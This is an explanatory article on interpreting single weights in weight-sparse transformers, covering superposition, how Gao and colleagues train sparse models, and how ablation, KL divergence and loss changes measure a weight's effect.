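# Interpreting individual weights in sparse-trained transformers

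## What a weight is and why single weights are hard to interpret

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and no one decides what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Those computations include the weights and the activations, which are the values the model computes on a given text.

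In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and researchers seldom try to explain single weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to exactly zero, which leaves far fewer to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) then asked whether a remaining weight has a short description that holds over all the kinds of text the model learned from. Weights are appealing to interpret partly because each one has the same value in every context. With a description of each weight, a person could come closer to reading a network like a computer program, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call an ambitious hope of the field in *Characterizing interference weights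 in a tiny language model*.

### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a transformer trained on Python code receives the line "from os import". The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In this example, each word is one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each coordinate of this vector is a residual channel. Every token position has its own vector, so channel 690 can hold one value at "from" and another at "import".

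Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. At "import", each attention head computes a query vector, compares it with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones, and converts the results into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes value vectors from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at "import". The vector at "import" can then carry the information that "from" stood two tokens earlier.

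The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. Neuron j computes

a_j = σ( Σ_i W_in[i, j] · h_i + b_j )

where h_i is the value in residual channel i, b_j is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A further matrix multiplies the neurons' activations and adds the products back into the residual channels. If one leaves aside the rescaling steps between layers, the vector after the last layer is simply the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added on the way, as Barez and colleagues show by writing the sum out. The model converts that final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. After "from os import", a well-trained model should give "path" a fair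 share.

A weight here is one entry of a matrix like W_in. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give the example of W_in[690, 1203] in block 6 of the sparse Python model, which connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203. At every position, the model multiplies the value in channel 690 by this weight and adds the product to the neuron's sum. Where the channel holds 0, the product is 0, so removing the weight changes nothing. Even a large product may have no effect, because the neuron's other inputs can outweigh it or σ can reduce the result to zero. Attention also has weight matrices, but the study samples weights only from MLP layers for its main results.

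### How far a prediction has moved

To find out what a weight does, one can remove it and compare the model's predictions before and after. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are the usual measures. Cross-entropy at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Its average over many positions is the loss, which training reduces. KL divergence takes no account of which token came next. It compares two whole sets of probabilities, P from the original model and Q from the changed one:

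KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

An example with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, shows how they differ. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the changed model gives each 0.5.

| Token that comes next | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | 0.693 | +0.470 |
| B | 1.609 | 0.693 | −0.916 |

The change hurts the prediction if A comes next and helps it if B does. In either case, the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916), or 0.193. This equals the expected change in cross-entropy if the original model's probabilities were exactly right. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

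A change in loss can be positive or negative, so changes at different positions can cancel out in the average. If A is the next token at 66% of such positions, the average change in loss is almost exactly zero, even though the predictions move by 0.193 at every one. Turner, Wu and Batson report this problem in a real model, where a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They define a weight's effectiveness as the size of its effect on the output, which they estimate with an approximation to KL divergence, and its helpfulness as the rise in loss when it is removed. They report that it takes a lot of text to establish the sign of the average helpfulness, and they used a billion tokens for a random sample of weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also use both kinds of measure, with KL divergence identifying the positions where a weight has an effect and the change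 in loss measuring the size of that effect.

### Superposition

In dense language models, a single weight can rarely be explained as a link between two concepts, even when we can measure its effect. If channel 690 stood for one concept and neuron 1203 for another, the weight between them would mean that one concept raises or lowers the other. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

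The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to store five artificial features, of differing importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

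The features in the pentagon overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its neighbours, as though they were faintly present. A nonlinear function can filter out much of this interference as long as few features occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same two conditions for superposition in general: only a few features are present at a time, and the model can tolerate small errors. In this literature, "sparse" describes features that are seldom present, not how many weights are zero. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features than a plane does, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

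The consequence for a single weight follows from a line of algebra. Suppose each feature k has a direction d_k in the residual stream and is present with strength x_k. The value in channel i is then h_i = Σ_k x_k · d_k[i], and what the weight passes on to neuron j is

W_in[i, j] · h_i = Σ_k x_k · W_in[i, j] · d_k[i]

The weight from channel i to neuron j affects every feature whose direction has a component along channel i. If channel i carries a bit of "inside a comment", "numeric token" and fifty other features, then changing the weight changes how neuron j responds to all of them. Neuron j probably represents a mix of features too. A training step that improves the weight for one of these uses may make it worse for another, so the trained value is a compromise between them.

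Single weights in dense transformers would also be hard to interpret without any crowding, because nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate them, rotate the matrices on either side to compensate, and get a model with the same predictions but practically every entry of W_in changed (again ignoring the rescaling between layers). The value of an individual entry therefore depends partly on which coordinates training happened to end up with. This is less of a problem for neurons because σ acts on each one separately. In a weight-sparse model, the residual channels are less arbitrary too, since nearly any rotation would turn the zeros into nonzero numbers.

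Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much connections have to share weights in a trained one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights. They calculated the direct connection between every pair of meaningful units, for instance from each input token to each output token, by multiplying together the matrices between them. The model has roughly 331 million of these connections, which they call virtual weights, or more than a hundred for every stored weight. Some make no sense. The largest one on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any influence it has makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to the compression of so many virtual weights into so few stored ones. The example shows that a large number in a trained network need not have a purpose, although the model is tiny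 and a virtual weight is calculated from stored weights rather than being one itself.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since other researchers have produced such neurons in networks with enough units to give every feature its own. For interpreting weights, the cause matters less than the mixing, because a weight between two units that each stand for several things also stands for several things. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that dense models contain rare exceptions, but superposition is their reason for turning to sparse models.

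### Two questions about the parts of a model

Most work in mechanistic interpretability starts from a behaviour. Researchers choose something the model can do, collect examples of it, and look for a circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that still does it. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks for this purpose, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found for this task has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel) and 9 edges. Each edge is one nonzero entry of a weight matrix, so the circuit describes what nine weights do together when the model closes a string.

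The explanation of those nine weights covers only string closing. All the examples are of strings about to close, so they can't show whether a weight also has an effect in import statements or arithmetic. Suppose a weight affects the predictions at 1,000 positions in a large body of code, 50 of them at the ends of strings. A circuit study could correctly report that the weight helps to close strings and still miss 95% of the places where it has an effect. Gao and colleagues also isolate a circuit by freezing every other node at its average activation. This tests whether the remaining parts are enough for the task, but does not show what else those parts do for the model.

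Edge counts from Gao and colleagues suggest how much a task-based explanation may leave out. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The task uses 9 of them and gives no information about the other 32. When Gao and colleagues checked their nodes against the whole range of training text, some kept exactly one meaning and some did not. They are still optimistic that one could work out this circuit without any task examples, because 41 is a small number. They are much less optimistic about a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, whose six main channels have 283 edges. The analysis also doesn't cover weights that play no part in any of the 20 tasks.

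Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore choose a weight without any behaviour in mind and ask what it does across the full range of text on which the model was trained. This approach also has a limitation, and neither it nor a circuit diagram can replace the other. Describing nine weights separately would not explain how the model closes a string, because that depends on how the weights act together, which a circuit diagram shows.

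### When a weight matters

"What does this weight do?" is still too broad a question to test on thousands of weights, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask when a weight matters, that is, on which inputs removing it measurably changes the model's output. Some months earlier, they had asked in a message whether someone could write a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or a Python function that correctly predicts when the weight matters. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reproduced that message in a newsletter, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. For W_in[690, 1203], the answer is a function that is true when the current token is "import" or "from" and false otherwise.

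The study sometimes describes a weight as "active" at such positions. The word can mislead, since the weight is the same number at every position. Whether the weight affects the output depends on the value in the channel, the neuron's other inputs and everything later in the network. It also depends on the choice of text, so a weight that has an effect only in French sentences would appear to do nothing in a collection of Python files.

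Knowing when a weight matters is not enough to know what it computes. The function for W_in[690, 1203] picks out two words, but it does not show whether the weight raises or lowers the activation of neuron 1203 at those words, what that neuron then adds to the residual stream, or which next tokens become more likely as a result. A weight that promotes the names of modules after "import" and a weight that suppresses closing brackets after "import" could have exactly the same function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list this among the limitations of their work. They also describe a neuron in a sparse model trained on short stories. Some of its input weights matter at verbs such as "said" and "whispered" and raise its activation, while others matter at "thought" and "believed" and lower it. In both cases the description is a list of verbs, so one has to go back to the model to learn whether the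 weight raises or lowers the activation.

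## How transformers are trained to have few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers by starting with a dense network, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and setting more and more of its weights to zero while it learns to predict Python code. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end of training. The details of this procedure matter for interpreting single weights because they determine which weights remain and what those weights do.

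### One step of training

In each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The AdamW optimizer then adjusts the weights. For each weight, it keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a learning rate, and also shrinks the weight slightly towards zero.

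Up to this point, nothing differs from ordinary training. Gao and colleagues then compare the entries of each weight matrix by absolute value, keep the k largest and set the rest to exactly zero. They keep the same share in every matrix, and they make the biases and token embeddings sparse too. Here is an invented matrix with six entries, of which the rule keeps three:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
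|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After zeroing | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

The third entry has shrunk, so it is set to zero and the fifth, which was zero before the step, is kept. A zero weight can become nonzero again because the gradients and running averages stay dense, so AdamW computes an update for every weight, including the zeros. But the weight has to exceed one of the retained weights in magnitude after a single step. The fourth entry only reached 0.03, so it is set back to zero.

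A weight's size is only a rough guide to its usefulness. A large weight that reads from a channel whose value is nearly always zero does almost nothing for the model, but the rule of keeping the largest weights would retain it for a while. If it gets no gradient, AdamW's weight decay shrinks it towards zero until another weight displaces it. Gao and colleagues also tried an older method that penalises a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero weights. On a toy language task, it gave slightly higher losses than keeping the largest weights at every level of sparsity.

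### Lowering the number of nonzero weights

At the start of training, k equals the full number of entries. It falls in a straight line over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models) and then stays fixed. If f is the final share of nonzero weights and T the total number of steps, the share kept at step t of the first half is

share(t) = 1 − (1 − f) · 2t/T

With f = 0.01, 50.5% of the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and 1% are nonzero from the midpoint on. Gao and colleagues intended the same schedule for the embeddings, the output matrix and the biases, but a bug made these become sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. They left the bug in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

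Gao and colleagues use a common learning-rate schedule, which rises over the first 1% of training and then declines, but they also multiply the rate by 1/√L0, where L0 is the current number of nonzero weights. When L0 falls to a hundredth of its starting value, this factor grows tenfold. Sparser models needed larger steps, and gradually lowering k brought no benefit without the factor. Larger steps may be needed because the smallest retained entry tends to be larger in a sparser matrix, so a zero entry has to change more in one step to replace it.

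An unusual batch of text can produce a very large gradient and destabilize training. Gao and colleagues therefore scale the gradient down whenever its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) exceeds 1. They found this clipping essential for stable training.

### Zeros in the activations

Before each attention and MLP part, GPT-2 rescales the residual vector with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average over all channels and divides by the standard deviation. If four channels hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, LayerNorm turns them into about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The channels that were zero now contribute through every weight that reads from them. Gao and colleagues instead use RMSNorm, which keeps zeros at zero because it only divides by the root mean square. In this example the root mean square is 2, so the result is 0, 0, 0 and 2.

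These transformers also set most activations to zero. Wherever an attention or MLP layer reads from the residual stream, computes intermediate values or writes back, a function called AbsTopK keeps the largest values by absolute size, generally a quarter of them, and replaces the rest with zero. With 2,048 channels, an MLP layer reads 512 nonzero values and 1,536 zeros at each position. The residual stream itself seldom contains exact zeros, because AbsTopK applies only to what a layer reads from it or writes to it. If AbsTopK zeroes a weight's input at one position, the weight can affect that position only through attention to earlier positions. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but very sparse activations made it worse again.

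The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) are sparse only in their activations. Most keep the 8, 16, 32 or 64 largest neuron activations in each MLP layer and set the others to zero, but their training does not push the weights towards zero. Few neurons contribute at any one position, yet each neuron still has a full set of input weights, so there are still millions of weights to explain.

Much of next-token prediction depends only on which token tends to follow the current one, so Gao and colleagues give their code models a deliberately dense bigram table for this information. The table has a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token, and the model adds the current token's row to its output scores. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It lowers the loss and reduces the need to store bigram frequencies in the MLP and attention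 weights, leaving more of those weights for other computations. They can still depend on a single token, as W_in[690, 1203] does on "import" and "from".

### Weights that training may not remove

Training keeps only the largest entries, with one exception. If zeroing an entry would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values, Gao and colleagues avoid zeroing it, however small it is. They did this to reduce the number of dead neurons, which no longer contribute anything. They are now unsure whether they would use the rule again, because it raises the loss, its effect on interpretability is unclear, and they suspect it keeps alive some irrelevant neurons that would otherwise have died.

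A nonzero weight is therefore not necessarily useful. The rule should affect many more neurons in the sparsest models, because their neurons have fewer nonzero input weights on average. If a neuron can read from 2,048 channels, it has about 20 nonzero input weights on average when 1% of the weights are nonzero, and about two when 0.1% are.

Weights in irrelevant neurons complicate any count of interpretable weights, because removing one changes almost nothing and so leaves nothing to describe. If Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled such weights, a smaller share would pass their test, but that would not be evidence that the useful weights are hard to describe.

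### Capability, width and cost

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the edges in a model's circuits for their 20 tasks, treating a model with fewer edges as more interpretable. They find the circuits by pruning, and a sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

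Making the model wider makes it more capable and its circuits simpler, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Doubling the width gives each matrix four times as many entries and the model twice as many neurons, so each neuron has half as many nonzero weights on average. The wider model can also do everything the narrower one can, because it has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. Specifying the position of one nonzero weight takes roughly log₂ N bits in a model with N weights, so quadrupling N adds two bits per nonzero weight. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, a summary for general readers, reports that bigger and sparser models could be increasingly capable, with increasingly simple circuits.

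Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could restrict each node of a circuit to two values, as should be possible if the node only indicates whether something is present. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test than sparser models of the same total size, although the results were very noisy. Some nodes that could not easily be restricted to two values were still understandable. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

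The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues found the slower units more efficient once fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but their training method can't yet take advantage of this because it also needs gradients for the zeros and starts from a dense model. They think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but not all of it, since even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

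In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues say that people are unlikely to train frontier models directly in this way. They have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still list scaling interpretable sparse models as a challenge in their 2026 survey. For comparison, the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a modest model by 2019 standards, contain about 85 million weights.

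### The four models in the study

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took their weights from four existing models, two sparse and two dense.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao code model | about 99% | Python code | CodeParrot |
| Drori, sparse | about 98% | SimpleStories | SimpleStories |
| Drori, dense | almost none | SimpleStories | SimpleStories |
| Pythia-70m | almost none | The Pile | The Pile |

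About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, compared with about 99.9% in the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained. For a model of the same size, that leaves ten times as many weights to explain. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, one of several released models, has 0.4 billion parameters, including zeros. If 1% were nonzero, it would have about 4 million nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that a sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so they may have used a smaller model, or their figure may be too low.

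Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated the training text for the code models. It consisted of 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python code. This text is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, instead. To check the substitution, they measured the code model's loss, which was 2.34 on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. The lower loss on CodeParrot rules out a gross mismatch, but it is weak evidence that CodeParrot closely resembles the original text, because a model trained on Python would probably do better on almost any Python than on French.

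Jacob Drori trained the second sparse model and its dense partner on SimpleStories, a collection of short English stories. The two have the same architecture and training text, so they are the study's best comparison for the effect of sparsity. Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters, also differs from the other three in how it was trained and on what text. It was trained on The Pile, a large and varied collection.

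It is unclear whether the output head of Drori's sparse model is dense or sparse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the model as a sparse core coupled to a dense output head, but Drori's training code follows Gao and colleagues' almost exactly, and their output matrix is sparse like their other matrices. This should matter little for the main results, because the sampled weights all come from MLP layers.

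The size of the pair is also uncertain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give the pair's sparsity and training text but not its width or depth, and Drori has shared more than one dense model on Hugging Face, under the username jacobcd52. Drori describes the one in *ss_dense* as having four layers and 512 residual channels, trained on 2 billion tokens. The file in *ss_d128_f1* is only 5.79 MB, enough for about 1.4 million numbers at four bytes each.

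### Starting from an existing dense model

Since sparse training takes so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside bridges, one before each attention part and each MLP part. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual vector into a vector for the sparse model, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Both are linear maps, and the encoder also applies AbsTopK.

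Training rewards good predictions by the sparse model and two kinds of agreement between the sparse and dense models. First, vectors converted from one model should match those the other model computes at the same place. Second, predictions started in one model and finished in the other should match the dense model's own. Training runs the dense model up to some layer, converts its vector and runs the sparse model's remaining layers, then does the same in reverse. For both kinds of mixed run, it penalises the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions. With L places to switch, there are 2^L possible mixtures of the two models, and training covers only those with a single switch.

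To test the result, Gao and colleagues used the bridges to carry a change from a four-layer sparse model into a four-layer dense one. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they had found a residual channel whose value depends on the type of quotation mark. They calculated how much this value would differ at each token if the string had opened with a single quotation mark. The bridge converted that difference into a change to the dense model's residual vectors. When they added this change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

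A second test involved the end of a line of Python, where "while True" should be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. Changing one channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was less steep. In both cases, a single channel in the sparse model corresponds at least partly to something the dense model uses. The evidence is preliminary and concerns channels chosen for particular tasks. The correspondence doesn't extend to single weights, because one sparse channel can map to a mixture of all the dense model's channels.

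Others have also begun to train bridges. asher577 shares *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a sparse model with two layers and 1,024 channels, along with bridges to Drori's small dense model. About 1.6% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero. Training used 3 billion tokens.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They take a dense weight matrix W and look for two sparse matrices, A and B, whose product is close to it:

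W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new intermediate unit, which reads from the few inputs where the column is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where the row is nonzero. Yan and colleagues fix the total number of nonzero entries, then improve A and B in turn within that limit. They compare the outputs of A · B with those of W on activations from real text, so that the few nonzero entries go where they matter most to the model's output. A version that uses no text reproduces W more accurately, but at high sparsity it changes the model's predictions more.

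A and B approximate a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small very well. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* reports that the loss rose by 0.0009 when half of the entries in A and B were zero and by 0.0083 when three quarters were. The paper counts nonzero entries relative to the size of W, so its percentages aren't exactly comparable to these fractions. Fitting the matrices took only 16,384 tokens. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters.

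When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors from each replacement added up, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values further, without changing their positions, lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.884 billion.

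That comparison leaves out the text that GPT-2 Small had already learned from, so it shows how little additional text the conversion needs once a dense model exists. The converted model is also much less sparse than the two sparse models of Gao and Drori in the interpretability study. Its 26.77 million nonzero weights equal about 32% of the number of weights in the original matrices, compared with 1% or 2% in those two models.

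It is unclear how far descriptions of these new weights would explain the original ones. An entry in W corresponds to a sum over all the intermediate units:

W[p, q] ≈ Σ_i A[p, i] · B[i, q]

A nonzero entry in A connects an input to a unit that the original model doesn't contain. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and can depend on the text, the starting values and the number of nonzero entries allowed. Two equally accurate decompositions of the same matrix could therefore give a researcher different sets of weights to describe.

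## Measuring what one weight does by removing it

To measure a weight's effect, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim run the model twice on the same text, once as trained and once with that weight set to zero. Researchers call this removal ablation. The model isn't retrained afterward, so the other weights can't adjust to the change.

At every token position, they calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. They rank the positions by this number and keep those that together make up 90% of the total. Here is an invented case with six positions:

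| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Running share of the total | 50% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Reaching 90% takes three positions, so the procedure keeps those three. In a real text, a weight with a narrow function should have most of its KL divergence at a small share of the positions. According to the message that Lin and colleagues reproduced, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also looked at examples from several bands of effect size, along with the values of the two units that the weight connects. The top of a ranking shows only a weight's strongest effects, which may not be typical.

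The same two runs give the loss change, ΔCE, which is the ablated model's average cross-entropy minus the original's. If ΔCE is positive, the model predicts the text worse without the weight.

The weight is zero at every position during the second run, and attention can carry the resulting changes to later positions. If removing a weight changes a neuron at "from", the prediction at "import" two tokens later may change too. The KL divergence can therefore be high at a position where the weight's input was zero.

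### From the weight to the prediction

Let w be the weight, h the value in its residual channel, and r the sum of the neuron's other inputs and its constant. The neuron's activation is σ(r + w·h), and removing the weight changes it to σ(r). The removal shifts the neuron's input by −w·h, and the function σ determines how much the activation changes as a result.

Drori's sparse model uses a σ called GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU(x) is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and the channel holds 2.0, so that removing the weight lowers the neuron's input by 1.6:

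| Other inputs and constant | Input with the weight | Input without it | Activation with the weight | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| −4 | −2.4 | −4 | −0.020 | −0.0001 |

In the first case, the activation falls by 1.72. In the second, it changes by only 0.02, even though the weight and the channel value are the same, because the other inputs make the neuron's total input so negative that an extra 1.6 has almost no effect.

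The neuron's output weights pass any change in its activation on to the residual stream. An output weight of 0.5 would turn the fall of 1.72 into a fall of 0.86 in one residual channel. In a weight-sparse model, few channels receive the change directly, but AbsTopK can spread it to other neurons. If the neuron drops out of the quarter that AbsTopK keeps, its activation becomes zero and another neuron takes its place, possibly one with no connection to the removed weight. Later layers can then amplify the change, cancel it, or be unaffected by it.

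The last step is the softmax, which converts the scores for all the tokens into probabilities. Suppose the ablation changes the score of one token by a small amount δ, and the original model gave that token a probability of p. The KL divergence is then approximately

KL ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · δ²

With δ = 0.1, this is 0.00125 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.000005 for a token with probability 0.001. A weight that only affects the scores of very unlikely tokens therefore has little effect on the predictions, even if it changes those scores a lot.

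### Why KL divergence and loss change can disagree

How closely the two measures agree depends on how accurate the original model is. Let T(x) be how often token x really comes next in a given context. The expected change in cross-entropy is

KL(P‖Q) + Σ_x (T(x) − P(x)) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P and Q are again the probabilities from the original and the ablated model. If the original model's probabilities are exactly right, the second term is zero and the two measures agree on average. If the original model makes a mistake that the ablation happens to correct, the second term is negative. It can cancel the first term or outweigh it, in which case the model does better without the weight.

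Even when the two averages agree, the loss change is much harder to measure than the KL divergence. For example, if a model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, and removing a weight lowers A's score by 0.1, then A's probability falls to 0.784 and the KL divergence is 0.0008. The cross-entropy rises by 0.021 when A comes next and falls by 0.079 when B does. If A and B occur with the model's original probabilities, these changes average to 0.0008, so they are roughly 25 and 100 times as large as their average. These ratios are even larger for weights with weaker effects, because halving the change in the score roughly halves the changes in cross-entropy but divides the KL divergence by about four.

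If the model's original probabilities are right and removing the weight has a small effect, the loss change has a mean equal to the average KL divergence, K, and a variance across positions of about 2K. As a rough estimate, reducing the standard error to half the mean therefore takes 8/K positions of text, which is 8,000 for a K of 0.001 and 8 million for a K of 0.000001. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real numbers are probably higher.

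Turner, Wu and Batson found the same difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They split their text into batches of 16,384 tokens and calculated the average change in loss in each batch when a weight was removed. Removing a weight that clearly helps over a billion tokens still typically lowers the loss in many batches.

The disagreement between the two measures is awkward for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who use both. They divide by ΔCE when they score a description, but a weight may have a strong effect at well-defined positions and still have a ΔCE close to zero.

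### The size of the effects

In all four models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found weights with effects ranging from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, measured as the absolute value of ΔCE. Removing W_in[690, 1203], the weight that matters at "import" and "from", changes the code model's loss of 2.34 by 0.00042, which is less than 0.02%.

These numbers are small partly because they are averages over every token in the text. If "import" and "from" make up 1% of the tokens and the weight has no effect anywhere else, the average change at those two words is 0.042, a hundred times the overall figure. A weight with a slight effect everywhere could have the same ΔCE.

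The sparse models have a sizeable group of weights with effects of at least 0.0001. Drori's dense model has very few, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none. Since Drori's two models are otherwise alike, the difference probably comes from the sparsity. This would make sense if a dense network spreads each task across many weights, while a sparse network has to use only a few.

Effects below 0.000001 are under the measurement's noise floor, where rounding errors can be as large as the effect. If a program stores the average loss as a 32-bit floating-point number, the possible values between 2 and 4 are about 0.00000024 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is only about four steps. In a figure showing the weights of one neuron, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use a more cautious limit and put an asterisk on every score from a weight with an effect below 0.00001.

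Many nonzero weights have effects below the floor. One neuron in Drori's sparse model has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim left 66 of them out of their analysis because their effects were too small to measure on 5,000 stories' worth of sequences. Rounding is a separate problem from the cancellation described above. More text helps establish whether a weight is useful on average, but it doesn't make the arithmetic more precise.

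A tiny effect from removing a weight is weak evidence that the weight has no function. It may matter only in text that the sample lacks, or another weight may do the same job and make up for its removal.

### Cheaper estimates

Ablation needs a separate run through the text for every weight. Testing 10,000 weights on a million tokens means processing 10 billion tokens, plus another million for the original model. Researchers who wanted to shrink neural networks had this problem long before anyone tried to interpret single weights, and they looked for ways to estimate the effects of removing weights without running each ablation.

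Calculus provides the usual starting point. If g is the slope of the average loss with respect to a weight w, and H is its curvature, then for a small weight

ΔCE ≈ −g·w + ½ · H · w²

The slope g is the gradient used in training, and backpropagation computes it for every weight at once. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so in a fully trained model the first term is close to zero for useful and useless weights alike, and only the second term can distinguish them.

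Optimal Brain Damage, a method from around 1990, ranks weights by this second term. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, so it drops the gradient, and it treats each weight separately. The resulting score is called the weight's saliency. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also accounts for interactions between weights. Turner and colleagues describe their measure of effectiveness as a direct descendant of these methods, because at a minimum the curvature matches the Fisher information, which one can calculate from the model's own probabilities. The p(1 − p) formula above is a simple example.

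Both terms describe the loss near the weight's current value, but setting the weight to zero may move it far from that value. Consider a ReLU neuron with a weight of −0.8, a channel value of 2.0 and other inputs that add up to 1.0. The total is −0.6, so the neuron's activation is zero. A slight change to the weight leaves the activation at zero, so the slope and curvature are both zero. Removing the weight raises the total to 1.0 and switches the neuron on. An estimate based on small changes therefore misses weights that keep a neuron off.

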